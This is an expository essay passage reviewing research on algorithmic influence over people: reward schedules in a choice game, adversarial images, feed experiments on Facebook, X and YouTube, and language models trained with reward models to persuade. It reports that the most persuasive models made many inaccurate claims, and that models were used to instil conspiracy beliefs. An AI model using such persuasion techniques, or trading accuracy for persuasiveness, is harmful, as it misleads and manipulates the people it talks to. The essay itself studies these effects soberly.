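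The squares game came from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein announced in 2019. They invited research teams to design reward schedules for it under the same rule of 25 rewards on each side. They wanted to know whether "choice engineers", who use mathematical models of how people learn, would do better than "choice architects", who rely on general psychological principles. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to fix the rewards in advance, too many to try them all.

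The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people through Mechanical Turk. Each person made 100 choices under a single entry, and the organisers assigned more people to entries that were doing well. In 2025 two papers drew seemingly opposite conclusions from the results. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein) concluded that choice engineering was the most successful method. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem) reported that its algorithm beat every other entry that wasn't based on a mathematical model of choice. The 262 people tested with that algorithm picked the target 69.8% of the time.

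The disagreement probably arose because the competition had two tracks. In the static track, teams fixed all the rewards in advance. In the dynamic track, a program could place each reward in response to what the player had done so far. The organisers said from the start that they would judge the tracks separately, and Shani-Narkiss and colleagues describe the organisers' 2023 preprint as an account of the static track. The organisers' conclusion therefore most likely concerns static schedules, whereas the pattern-based algorithm was a dynamic entry.

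According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the organisers' winning schedule used a model called CATIE, which combines several tendencies in people's choices, such as sticking with the last option and following trends. The university says this schedule significantly outperformed those based on Q-learning and on intuition. But *Behind RaCaS*, a post by a member of the rival team, reports that the best of the team's static schedules based on intuition led people to the target about 64% of the time, which was not significantly different from the winner's result. These statements could both be true if the university compared the winning schedule with the intuitive ones as a group.

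The dynamic algorithm's win doesn't show that intuition beats mathematics either, because it could react to each player and the static schedules could not. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' two versions beat the best static schedule by about five percentage points. The adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues had trained is a fairer comparison, since it could also react and played the same game under the same rule. That adversary, a neural network that had practised on a surrogate, scored 70%, practically the same as the algorithm two researchers had built from a good idea about psychology, although it was tested on a separate group of people.

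### The lure of a pattern

The idea for the algorithm RaCaS, short for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick", came from colleagues who tested early versions of the team's static schedules. According to *Behind RaCaS*, these colleagues kept saying they had figured out the logic. The team concluded that people might enjoy being able to predict rewards, and built the algorithm around this.

At first, every second click on the target is rewarded. After 11 choices, the reward comes on every third click, then every fourth, and in the middle of the game every fifth, before rewards become more frequent again. A player who keeps clicking on the target can work out the pattern, notice when it changes, and work out the new one. If they try the other square, the pattern stops until they commit to the target again. After ten unrewarded clicks in a row, an easier version of the pattern returns.

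RaCaS places most of the other square's rewards at moments when the target also carries a reward, so a player who has learned the pattern will choose the target then. It leaves the rest for the end of the game, when many players have stopped choosing the other square.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues take the result as evidence that people value regularity for its own sake. They may be right, but RaCaS also hid rewards, so players who compared what they had found on each square had good reason to prefer the target. The published averages imply that people found rewards on about 27% of their clicks on the target (roughly 19 of 70) and 21% on the other square (six or seven of 30). The competition didn't include a version that hid rewards equally well without a pattern, so nobody knows how much the pattern added. The researchers acknowledge that risk aversion or a feeling of control could also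 explain the effect, and suggest varying the regularity and asking players what they thought was happening.

Players misled by the pattern lost a little money. Those who put 40–60% of their choices on the target found 28 rewards on average, compared with 24.6 for everyone else. They may have been more attentive to begin with, so this comparison could exaggerate the cost of the bias. Comparing algorithms is more reliable, because the organisers assigned players to them at random. RaCaS players found about 25.4 rewards, roughly what they would have earned by clicking at random. Under the other entries, players who split their choices that evenly averaged 30.6 and the rest 28.6. Playing under RaCaS therefore cost people about three to five cents out of a possible 50.

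### Images computed with gradients

In the squares game, the adversary had to discover by trial and error what moved the surrogate. With images, researchers can use gradients, which are much more efficient. In ordinary training, gradient descent changes a network's weights to reduce its error on a given picture. The same calculation can instead leave the weights alone and change the picture:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla_x L$$

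x is the list of the picture's pixel values and L is the network's error. ∇ₓL measures how much a small change to each pixel would increase L, so each step increases the network's error. After each step, the program shrinks the total change if it exceeds a fixed limit. The result is an adversarial image, which may look like a school bus to a person while the network labels it an ostrich. To get a particular wrong label, the program instead reduces the error with respect to that label.

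Nobody can compute such gradients through a person, but an adversarial image made for one network often fools other networks, which suggests that it might fool people too.

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) tested whether images altered to fool neural networks also fool people. The researchers altered images to fool ten networks at once, after adding a layer to each network that blurred the picture toward the edges, as the human eye does. The changes were visible, and in the main test they altered brightness by up to 32 steps on a scale of 255. The 38 participants saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns that interrupted the brain's processing of the image. They then chose between two answers, such as cat and dog.

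People made more mistakes on the altered images than on the originals. To check whether the changes had just made the pictures harder to see, the researchers also added the same changes upside down. Most people did worse with the changes the right way up. For cats and dogs, this was true of 22 out of 35 people. In another test, with changes of up to 40 steps, neither of the answers offered was correct. For example, people might have to say whether an aeroplane, altered to look like a dog to the networks, was a cat or a dog. They chose the networks' answer more often than would be expected by chance.

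The images generally did not fool people who had unlimited time. Elsayed and colleagues nevertheless suggested, without testing it, that someone might alter a photograph of a politician to make the politician look more or less trustworthy.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, were more sceptical about the similarity between people and networks. They found that people agreed only weakly with networks on adversarial images, and that agreement varied a lot between images. Much of it seemed to come from educated guesses, based on features such as colour and on the few answers available. When they controlled for these factors in five experiments, agreement fell to near chance.

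Later experiments found that altered images could influence people even when they weren't rushed. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues gave people time to look at two slightly altered versions of the same picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People's choices matched the networks' preferences somewhat more often than chance. But people had to pick one, so the test can detect a slight leaning even in someone who plainly sees that neither picture shows a cat.

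*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reported much larger effects. The study used networks trained on adversarial images to make them harder to fool. Changes that fool such a network also tend to look meaningful to people. The researchers recruited 119 people through Mechanical Turk, showed them each picture for 200 milliseconds, and asked which of nine kinds of animal was in it.

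At the largest change the researchers focused on, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When they steered people towards a particular animal, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected by chance. Changes designed with ordinary networks had almost no effect on people's answers. The changes disrupted people's judgements about as often at all viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds.

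The changes were small compared with the difference between two photographs, but people could probably see most of them. Changes were limited to 30 on a scale where two typical photographs are about 130 apart. A change of 30, spread evenly, would shift every colour value by about 8% of its full range.

It is debatable whether these people made a mistake. If a program adds faint features of a crab to a picture of a dog, "crab" may be a reasonable answer. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal, within the same limit, had no measurable effect, which is some evidence against a trivial explanation. The networks' changes altered what people saw far more efficiently. Even so, the ability to add crab features efficiently is less worrying than the ability to make people see a crab that isn't there.

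As with the squares game, the choice of surrogate made a large difference. The ordinary networks could also recognise animals, but only networks that made mistakes similar to people's were useful for steering people.

### Sentences that drive the brain's language areas

Greta Tuckute and colleagues did something similar with language in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (2024). Five people read 1,000 varied sentences in a brain scanner. The researchers used the language model GPT-2 XL to build a surrogate that predicted how strongly the brain's language areas would respond to any sentence. They searched about 1.8 million sentences for those with the highest and lowest predicted responses, and showed a selection to three new people, displaying each sentence for two seconds.

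The sentences the researchers had picked to increase the response in the brain's language areas produced one about 86% stronger than ordinary sentences did, and those picked to suppress it produced one about 97% weaker. The effects carried over to people whose brain data the researchers had not used to build the model.

However, a strong response in these areas mostly means that a sentence takes some work to process. The driving sentences tended to be surprising or oddly put together, while the suppressing ones were plain and predictable, and neither kind had to be convincing. Using this method for persuasion would require a brain measurement that tracked whether people believed what they read, and a model that predicted that measurement.

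### From one-cent choices to beliefs

The players presumably wanted money both before and after the squares game. The algorithm probably changed their estimate of which square paid better, creating a small false belief using only true feedback. The game supports one part of Chollet's argument, that someone who controls what a person learns about a subject can mislead them without lying.

But the algorithm had unusually complete control. Players could learn about the squares only by clicking on them, and the algorithm decided the result of every click. Two players who compared results might soon have realised that the other square gave rewards too. Outside the experiment, someone choosing a job can ask people who work there, and someone forming a view about taxes hears about them from many sources that no single algorithm controls.

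Players also had little reason to be careful, since RaCaS cost them no more than a few cents. People usually think harder about decisions that could cost them a year's salary. But many everyday choices online have stakes about as low as the game's. Someone picking the next video rarely investigates the alternatives, and the platform decides which ones they see. The results of these games apply best to choices like that.

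Even there, the effects would probably be smaller. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report an effect size of 1.16, meaning the average player's bias was 1.16 times the typical spread between players. For comparison, they cite a meta-analysis of nudges, small changes in how people encounter a choice, such as making one option the default. It put the average effect at 0.04 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish successes. Most nudges don't adapt to the individual, so an algorithm could do better, but the gap suggests how much influence can shrink outside a controlled game.

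The surrogate would also be hard to build for major life decisions. The 484 recorded games contained about 48,000 choices between the same two squares, with varied rewards and an immediate result each time. No comparable record exists for decisions about whether to have children or change religion, which people make even more rarely than decisions about how to vote. A developer could fit a model to whatever data there is, but the Q-learning adversary scored poorly against the human-trained surrogate, which shows how badly steering can go when the model is wrong.

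None of these experiments tested whether the influence lasted. Nobody invited the players back a week later to see whether they still favoured the left square, or had them play the trust game with a new partner to see whether the selfish adversary had made them more suspicious.

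## 2020 to 2026: field experiments on what social media feeds change

Chollet argued that whoever runs a social media feed could control what its users believe. For years, only the platforms could test this on real feeds. In 2020 Meta, then called Facebook, let academics change the Facebook and Instagram feeds of tens of thousands of consenting users during the US presidential election. Later researchers ran experiments without a platform's help by rearranging feeds in users' browsers or paying users to change a setting.

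### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Facebook and Instagram normally use an algorithm to choose which posts appear first. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, tested what happened when people saw the newest posts first instead. The experiment ran for three months from late September 2020. It had around 40,000 volunteers, according to a press report, *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023).

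People used both platforms less without the algorithm. People with the algorithm spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average American user, and people without it spent 37% more, a drop of about a fifth. The press report says that time on the platforms fell by about half, but this seems to be a misreading. The chronological feed contained more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook it contained less uncivil language. People's political attitudes did not measurably change.

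A second experiment looked at echo chambers. *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) found that most of what American users saw on Facebook came from sources that shared their politics, although little of it was political news. For three months, the researchers cut posts from these sources by about a third for some of the 23,377 users in the experiment. According to Dartmouth's *Researchers Examine ‘Like-Minded Sources’ on Social Media* (2023), this had no measurable effect on political beliefs or attitudes either. A third experiment removed reshared posts. People then knew slightly less about the news, but the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown* reports that their attitudes stayed the same.

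How much these results rule out depends on their precision. One of the main outcomes was affective polarisation, which means disliking the other party and its supporters more than one's own. The estimated effects on it had a margin of error of about 0.03 standard deviations either way. The economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that affective polarisation in the US rose by 1.08 standard deviations in roughly forty years, or about 0.027 a year. The experiments could therefore have missed an effect as large as an average year's rise. That would be a large effect for a feed to have in about six weeks, which is how far into the experiment people answered the surveys on average.

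Other evidence makes it less likely that social media caused most of the rise in US polarisation. The rise began about twenty years before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012, polarisation grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet, and many other countries have had no similar increase.

### Was the algorithm on its best behaviour?

The volunteers who kept the algorithm were the comparison group, so the results depend on how the algorithm worked at the time. Around the election, Facebook made emergency changes to its feed to limit false claims about voter fraud. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues (2024) argued in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that these changes reduced misinformation in the comparison group's feeds. Readers could therefore wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal algorithm protects people from misinformation better than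 a chronological feed does.

This is a strong objection to the finding about untrustworthy sources. It matters less for the finding about attitudes, because the experiment had already been running for more than a month by election day. But Facebook had also reduced partisan content before the experiment began, so the researchers were comparing the chronological feed with an algorithm that showed less of it than usual. An algorithm that showed more might have had a greater effect on people's attitudes.

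### What people engage with and what they say they want

Chollet's remedy was to let users choose what their feeds optimize for. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, give some idea of what people would choose. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to respond to them, for example by replying or by spending two minutes on a tweet. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

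The tweets the algorithm chose were more partisan and more hostile to the user's political opponents than those in the chronological feed, both by 0.24 standard deviations. This difference is fairly small. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the algorithm's average tweet would be more hostile than about 59% of the chronological ones. The difference in anger was larger, at 0.75 standard deviations among political tweets. Users also felt somewhat worse about their opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations, after reading the algorithm's tweets.

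Overall, users liked the algorithm's choices slightly more than the chronological ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked its political choices less (by 0.18). Yet Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied a similar mismatch among 715 American users and traced it to tensions in what people engage with.

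Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets that user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the user's opponents and less hostility toward the user's own side. Hostility toward opponents stayed about the same. If Maria could set the target for her feed, she might remove insults by people who want the airport and keep insults aimed at them.

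The researchers largely fixed this with a small change, picking the less hostile tweet when a user wanted two equally. The resulting feed contained much less hostility toward opponents and did not show people more of their own side. However, someone other than the user had to decide that hostility was bad.

The study compared feeds at a single point in time and recorded how people said they felt right after reading each tweet. It did not test whether the feelings lasted.

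### Moving hostile posts up and down

By 2024 researchers could change a feed without the platform's permission. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to rearrange posts on X (formerly Twitter) while the page loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what people saw.

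The experiment took place in the summer of 2024, during the US presidential campaign, and 1,256 people completed it. After three days with their normal feeds, some people spent a week with hostile posts pushed far down their feeds. Others got about 11 extra hostile posts a day that agreed with their own politics. Control groups kept their normal feeds. Most participants reported noticing no effect on their experience of X.

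The day after the experiment ended, participants rated how warmly they felt toward people in the opposing party, from 0 to 100 degrees. People who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Each interval nearly includes zero, but the two experiments support each other because their effects went in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted.

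Piccardi and colleagues compare these effects to about three years of rising polarisation in the US. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi told Science Media Centre Spain that a two-degree shift may look small but is meaningful in this field. Both points are fair, though three years sounds larger than two degrees because polarisation rises slowly. When the researchers surveyed people inside the feed during the experiment, anger and sadness moved by about four to five points on a 100-point scale, but they found no significant effect on either in the final survey. At least some of a feed's effects therefore seem to fade quickly.

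The experiment is also relevant to Russell's worry that an algorithm could get more clicks by making people more extreme. People who had become colder toward the other party did not use X significantly more, or like or repost significantly more of what they saw. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. An algorithm that maximises engagement might therefore show people hostile posts mainly because they are political. A week is too short to rule out Russell's mechanism, since users who become more extreme might not click more until months later.

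### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In the experiments on Facebook and Instagram, researchers took the algorithm away from people, many of whom had used it for years. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also tested the effects of switching an algorithm on. X lets users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American users to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About three quarters of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand. Some people therefore switched the algorithm on, some switched it off, and the rest kept the feed they already had.

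The table shows how people who switched differed from those who had started with the same feed and kept it, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Switched the algorithm on | Switched it off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
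| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off were. The comparison for switching it off included about three times as many people, so a smaller sample doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers combined all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. The estimate for switching it off was 0.02, also in a conservative direction, which could easily be chance. An equal and opposite effect would have been 0.12 in a liberal direction.

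The algorithm cut posts by news organisations from 26.7% of the feed to 11.3% and raised posts by political activists from 21.5% to 27.3%. It also promoted conservative posts more than liberal ones. Switching it on seems to have influenced mainly Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to be sure. Neither switching it on nor switching it off changed which party people supported or how polarised they were.

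Gauthier and colleagues think the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off comes partly from the accounts people follow. Suppose the algorithm shows Maria a post by an activist who supports the airport, and she follows him. If she later switches to the chronological feed, she will still see his posts. The data fit this explanation. The researchers looked at what people who had switched the algorithm on would have seen in a chronological feed. The share from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never switched, a relative increase of about 60%.

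But nobody in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off again, so the researchers could not directly observe whether opinions lasted after the change. They inferred that opinions lasted by comparing two groups that had started with different feeds. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated on average, and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the effect, but these people could also differ in ways that nobody measured, such as how much they like to control what they see.

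### Recommendations on YouTube

Most of the evidence suggests that YouTube's algorithm plays a smaller role in leading viewers from ordinary videos to extreme ones than people often claim. Milli and colleagues note that viewers often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) compared real viewers with bots that started with the same viewing histories and then followed only YouTube's recommendations. The bots watched less partisan content than the people did, especially when they had copied someone who watched a lot of it.

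To test whether recommendations change opinions, Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) built a video site that looked like YouTube. Their paper, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, reports four experiments in which nearly 9,000 people chose among real videos on political topics such as gun control and the minimum wage. The researchers made the recommendations either balanced or slanted, and in some cases increasingly one-sided as people kept watching. The slant had little effect on people's opinions about these policies.

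The researchers had complete control over the recommendations, an advantage over most studies of real platforms. But people used the site only briefly and knew they were in a study. The experiments are good evidence that a short spell of slanted recommendations does little to change people's views on familiar issues, but much weaker evidence about the effects of watching YouTube every night for years.

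### Why the results differ

These results conflict less than they appear to, because the experiments changed different things and measured different outcomes. Changing the order of posts on Facebook changed people's exposure to many types of content at once, and the effects of some of those changes may have cancelled out. For instance, people saw more from untrustworthy sources but less uncivil language. Piccardi and colleagues changed people's exposure only to posts they had good reason to think would polarise them.

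The type of opinion also seems to matter. Most people have had years to decide how they feel about Democrats and Republicans, but in 2023 they were still forming views on the investigations into Trump. Seven weeks of a different feed would plausibly change their views on the investigations more than their feelings about the parties.

If people keep seeing the accounts an algorithm led them to follow, leaving a platform should have more effect than switching its algorithm off. Some evidence supports this. In 2018 Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to stay off Facebook for a month, and their scores on an index of political polarisation fell. But the index included a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view, which depends on whether they use Facebook. Without that question, the effect was about half as large and might have been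 due to chance. A similar experiment in 2020 found a drop in support for Trump that did not meet the researchers' own standard for significance.

All these experiments also leave out how the algorithm changes what people post, which could be a large effect. An algorithm that rewards angry posts gives politicians, journalists and ordinary users a reason to write more of them. Someone who switches to a chronological feed still sees posts by people who have spent years learning what the algorithm rewards. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand people can't measure this effect, because everyone else keeps writing for the algorithm.

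### A feed with a belief as its target

The experiments suggest that feeds can shift some of people's opinions by a few points. None of them tested Chollet's further claim that a company could choose a belief and adjust the feed until people held it. X's feed moved some users toward conservative views, but this doesn't show that anyone had chosen those views as a target. Gauthier and colleagues mention an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought Twitter.

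The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues comes closest to Chollet's loop because it had nearly all the parts. The researchers could adjust the feed, and their surveys inside it measured how people felt about the other party. But they chose the rule for ranking posts in advance and did not use the survey answers to improve it, which a platform could do.

A platform would have enough data to do this for large groups. The experiment that reduced hostile posts had 727 participants and a margin of error of about two degrees. It would have needed about 1,300 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 2.11 degrees. If 100 million users answered such surveys, a platform could run more than 70,000 comparisons of that size every week, keep the best ranking rules and try new variations on them.

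Doing the same for one person would be much harder. Suppose Maria's answers vary by about ten degrees (one standard deviation) from one survey to the next, for no particular reason. The rule of thumb used earlier for votes and clicks then gives

$$n = \frac{16 \times 10^2}{2^2} = 400$$

answers under each version of her feed to detect a difference of two degrees. Participants in the experiment answered this question about 13 times in ten days. At that rate, a single comparison would take Maria more than a year and a half.

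Nobody knows how far such a loop could move people, even as a group. If a feed pushed people by two degrees every week and half of the accumulated effect faded each week, the total would level off at four degrees. If only a tenth faded, it would level off at twenty, which could change how a country's politics works. Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth toward the other party one day after the experiment ended, so we can't tell from their results which figure is closer to the truth.

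## 2023 to 2026: language models trained to persuade

Unlike any of the feed experiments, later studies trained language models to raise a score based on people's beliefs. Conversations suit this training well because researchers can ask people for their opinion just before and just after one, which gives a score within about ten minutes. Training on such scores made models somewhat more persuasive. The most persuasive models also tended to make more false claims.

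### Belief change as a reward

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, describe a very large test of this, which the journal *Science* published. Their method had three steps:

1. British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot that had instructions to argue for one side, and rated it again. The researchers collected 56,283 such conversations with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.
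2. They trained another copy of GPT-4o as a reward model. It read a conversation up to some point and predicted how far the person's opinion would move.
3. In conversations with new people, a chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn. The reward model scored them, and the person saw only the one with the highest score.

The reward model stands in for the British public, much as the network stood in for players in the squares game. It only selects replies and doesn't change the chatbot's weights, but a developer could also use its scores for reinforcement learning.

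How much selection can achieve depends on how different the possible replies are. Suppose their true effects on a person follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ, and the reward model's predictions correlate with those effects at ρ. Choosing the best-looking of 12 replies instead of a random one then gains, on average,

$$1.63\,\rho\,\sigma$$

If σ is one point and ρ is 0.3, each choice gains about half a point. With 20 replies, the factor rises only to 1.87. If the replies are nearly the same, even a perfect reward model gains almost nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this as one reason their method improved commercial models less, since those models' replies vary less.

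The researchers also trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, but this had no clear effect on how persuasive the models were. One possible reason is that many of those conversations went well because the person was ready to be convinced, and copying the chatbot's side doesn't make other people readier.

The researchers completed this cycle only once. A company could retrain the reward model on the new conversations and repeat the process every month, but the experiment doesn't show how much more persuasive the model would become.

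### What made models more persuasive

The whole study involved 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Some people talked with a model that tried to persuade them, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no such conversation. The table shows how much each change added to a model's effect, in points on the 100-point scale.

| Change | Added effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
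| Reward model, with open models | 2.3 |
| Reward model, with commercial models | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Giving the model personal information | 0.4 |

Computing power had a clear effect among models given the same post-training. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the effect was 0.3 points and could easily have been zero. The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size, so the difference between them most likely comes from OpenAI's post-training, whose details are not public.

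The reward model raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about six points to about nine, level with the older GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with few resources could therefore build very persuasive systems. But the reward model was a version of GPT-4o, so anyone copying this exact method would still need a large model to do the scoring.

The small effect of personal information is surprising given Cambridge Analytica's claims. The researchers tried three ways of using it, and in some versions they gave the model or reward model a person's age, education, politics and reasons for their opinion. No version added more than one point. Other experiments have found gains of around three points, and Bengio and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Even without a profile, a chatbot adapts to what a person writes, which may leave little for a profile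 to add.

Conversation mattered more. It was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message with GPT-4o, and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5, a larger model.

### Persuasion through facts

The models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of opinion change. Telling a model to use strategies from psychology, such as appealing to people's moral values or drawing out their views before arguing, made it less persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible.

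The researchers used a second AI system to check 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims accurate. But accuracy fell in the conditions that made models more persuasive. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, models moved people by 15.9 points on average and made 22 claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate.

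But false claims do not seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not persuade people more. The false claims more likely appear because a model that has to produce many facts runs out of good ones.

Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had already shown in 2024 that facts can change beliefs many people considered almost impossible to change. They asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, then had a model argue against those reasons. In one conversation, which Bengio and colleagues reprint, a participant thought burning jet fuel could not have melted the steel in the World Trade Center. The model replied that steel doesn't need to melt to fail, since it loses about half its strength at 650 degrees Celsius. Among 2,190 participants, belief fell by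 16.5 points, and the effect remained two months later.

To find out why this worked, Costello, Pennycook and Rand removed possible causes one at a time in *Just the Facts* (2026). In their first experiment, the usual conversation reduced belief by 10.9 points. The reduction was about the same when they told participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the conversation as a debate, or told the model to inform instead of persuade. When they told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning, the reduction was only 3.8 points. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, so the other changes may have had smaller effects that it missed.

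In a second experiment, a single message that addressed the person's own reasons reduced belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation and 1.4 for a chat about something unrelated. Most believers still believed after a full conversation, but between a sixth and a quarter of those who began on the "true" side of the scale ended on the "false" side.

Few people would object to this kind of persuasion. The model gave people reasons they could examine, and it persuaded them even when they knew its purpose. But it did not necessarily make them better at examining reasons by themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) found that people believed less misinformation after talking to a model but gained no lasting skill at telling true claims from false ones.

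### Debate champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with skilled, highly motivated human persuaders. All the human persuaders except the ordinary online workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The people being persuaded did not know whether they were chatting with a person or a model. In the first three experiments, they discussed ten British policy questions, while the control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

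| Persuaders | Preparation | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | The tournament, about 13 conversations each | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the questions | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Chose the questions and had about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
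| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could have been due to chance. None of the persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average once the researchers allowed for chance.

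The AI's advantage came largely from speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited it to short replies at human speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. So the models may be no better than a good debater at choosing an argument, but they can present many more arguments in the same ten or fifteen minutes.

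Readers were also poor at telling which of those arguments to trust. How strongly they suspected their partner of lying barely correlated with how many of the partner's claims were false (0.05). False claims were about as strongly associated with opinion change as true ones. The method that corrects conspiracy theories can therefore also spread them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which Costello and others used models to persuade people to believe conspiracy theories.

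In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give some of it to Save the Children after talking either to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers increased donations by about 7p and the AI by about 21p, compared with a conversation about something else. This is good evidence that AI can change what people do as well as what they say, although giving away part of an unexpected pound is an easy decision.

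The comparison also favored the AI. Canvassers could not use their voice or face, or paste in prepared text. They were strangers to the people they were trying to persuade, and a friend or family doctor might do much better against the same model.

### Why the effects could be smaller outside the laboratory

In September 2026 the researchers asked participants for their opinions again, typically ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 people who answered, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not clearly different from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

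In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If the effect kept shrinking by 60% a month, almost none would be left after ten months. The two studies used different models and questions, but together they suggest that most of the effect fades quickly and a small part lasts much longer.

Repeated conversations could have a larger effect. Suppose each monthly conversation moves someone by ten points and 40% of any earlier movement remains by the next one. By the formula used earlier for weekly pushes, the total just after each conversation would level off at 10/(1 − 0.4), or about 17 points. But this assumes the tenth conversation works as well as the first, and by then the model may have used its best arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations among the questions still to be studied.

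The participants were also paid volunteers who had agreed to have a conversation. In the 2025 study they could stop after two exchanges without losing their fee, yet they continued for seven on average, so they seem to have been interested. Outside a survey, a campaign has to get people's attention first. If it texts a million voters and 1% have a full conversation, an effect of 12.9 points on those who take part averages 0.13 points across everyone contacted, and about 0.02 points ten months later.

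Both studies mostly measured the effect of ten minutes of persuasion by one side, with no response from the other. Real audiences also hear from rival persuaders. If two parties use equally good models, much of their influence may cancel out, as seems to happen with ordinary campaigning in general elections.

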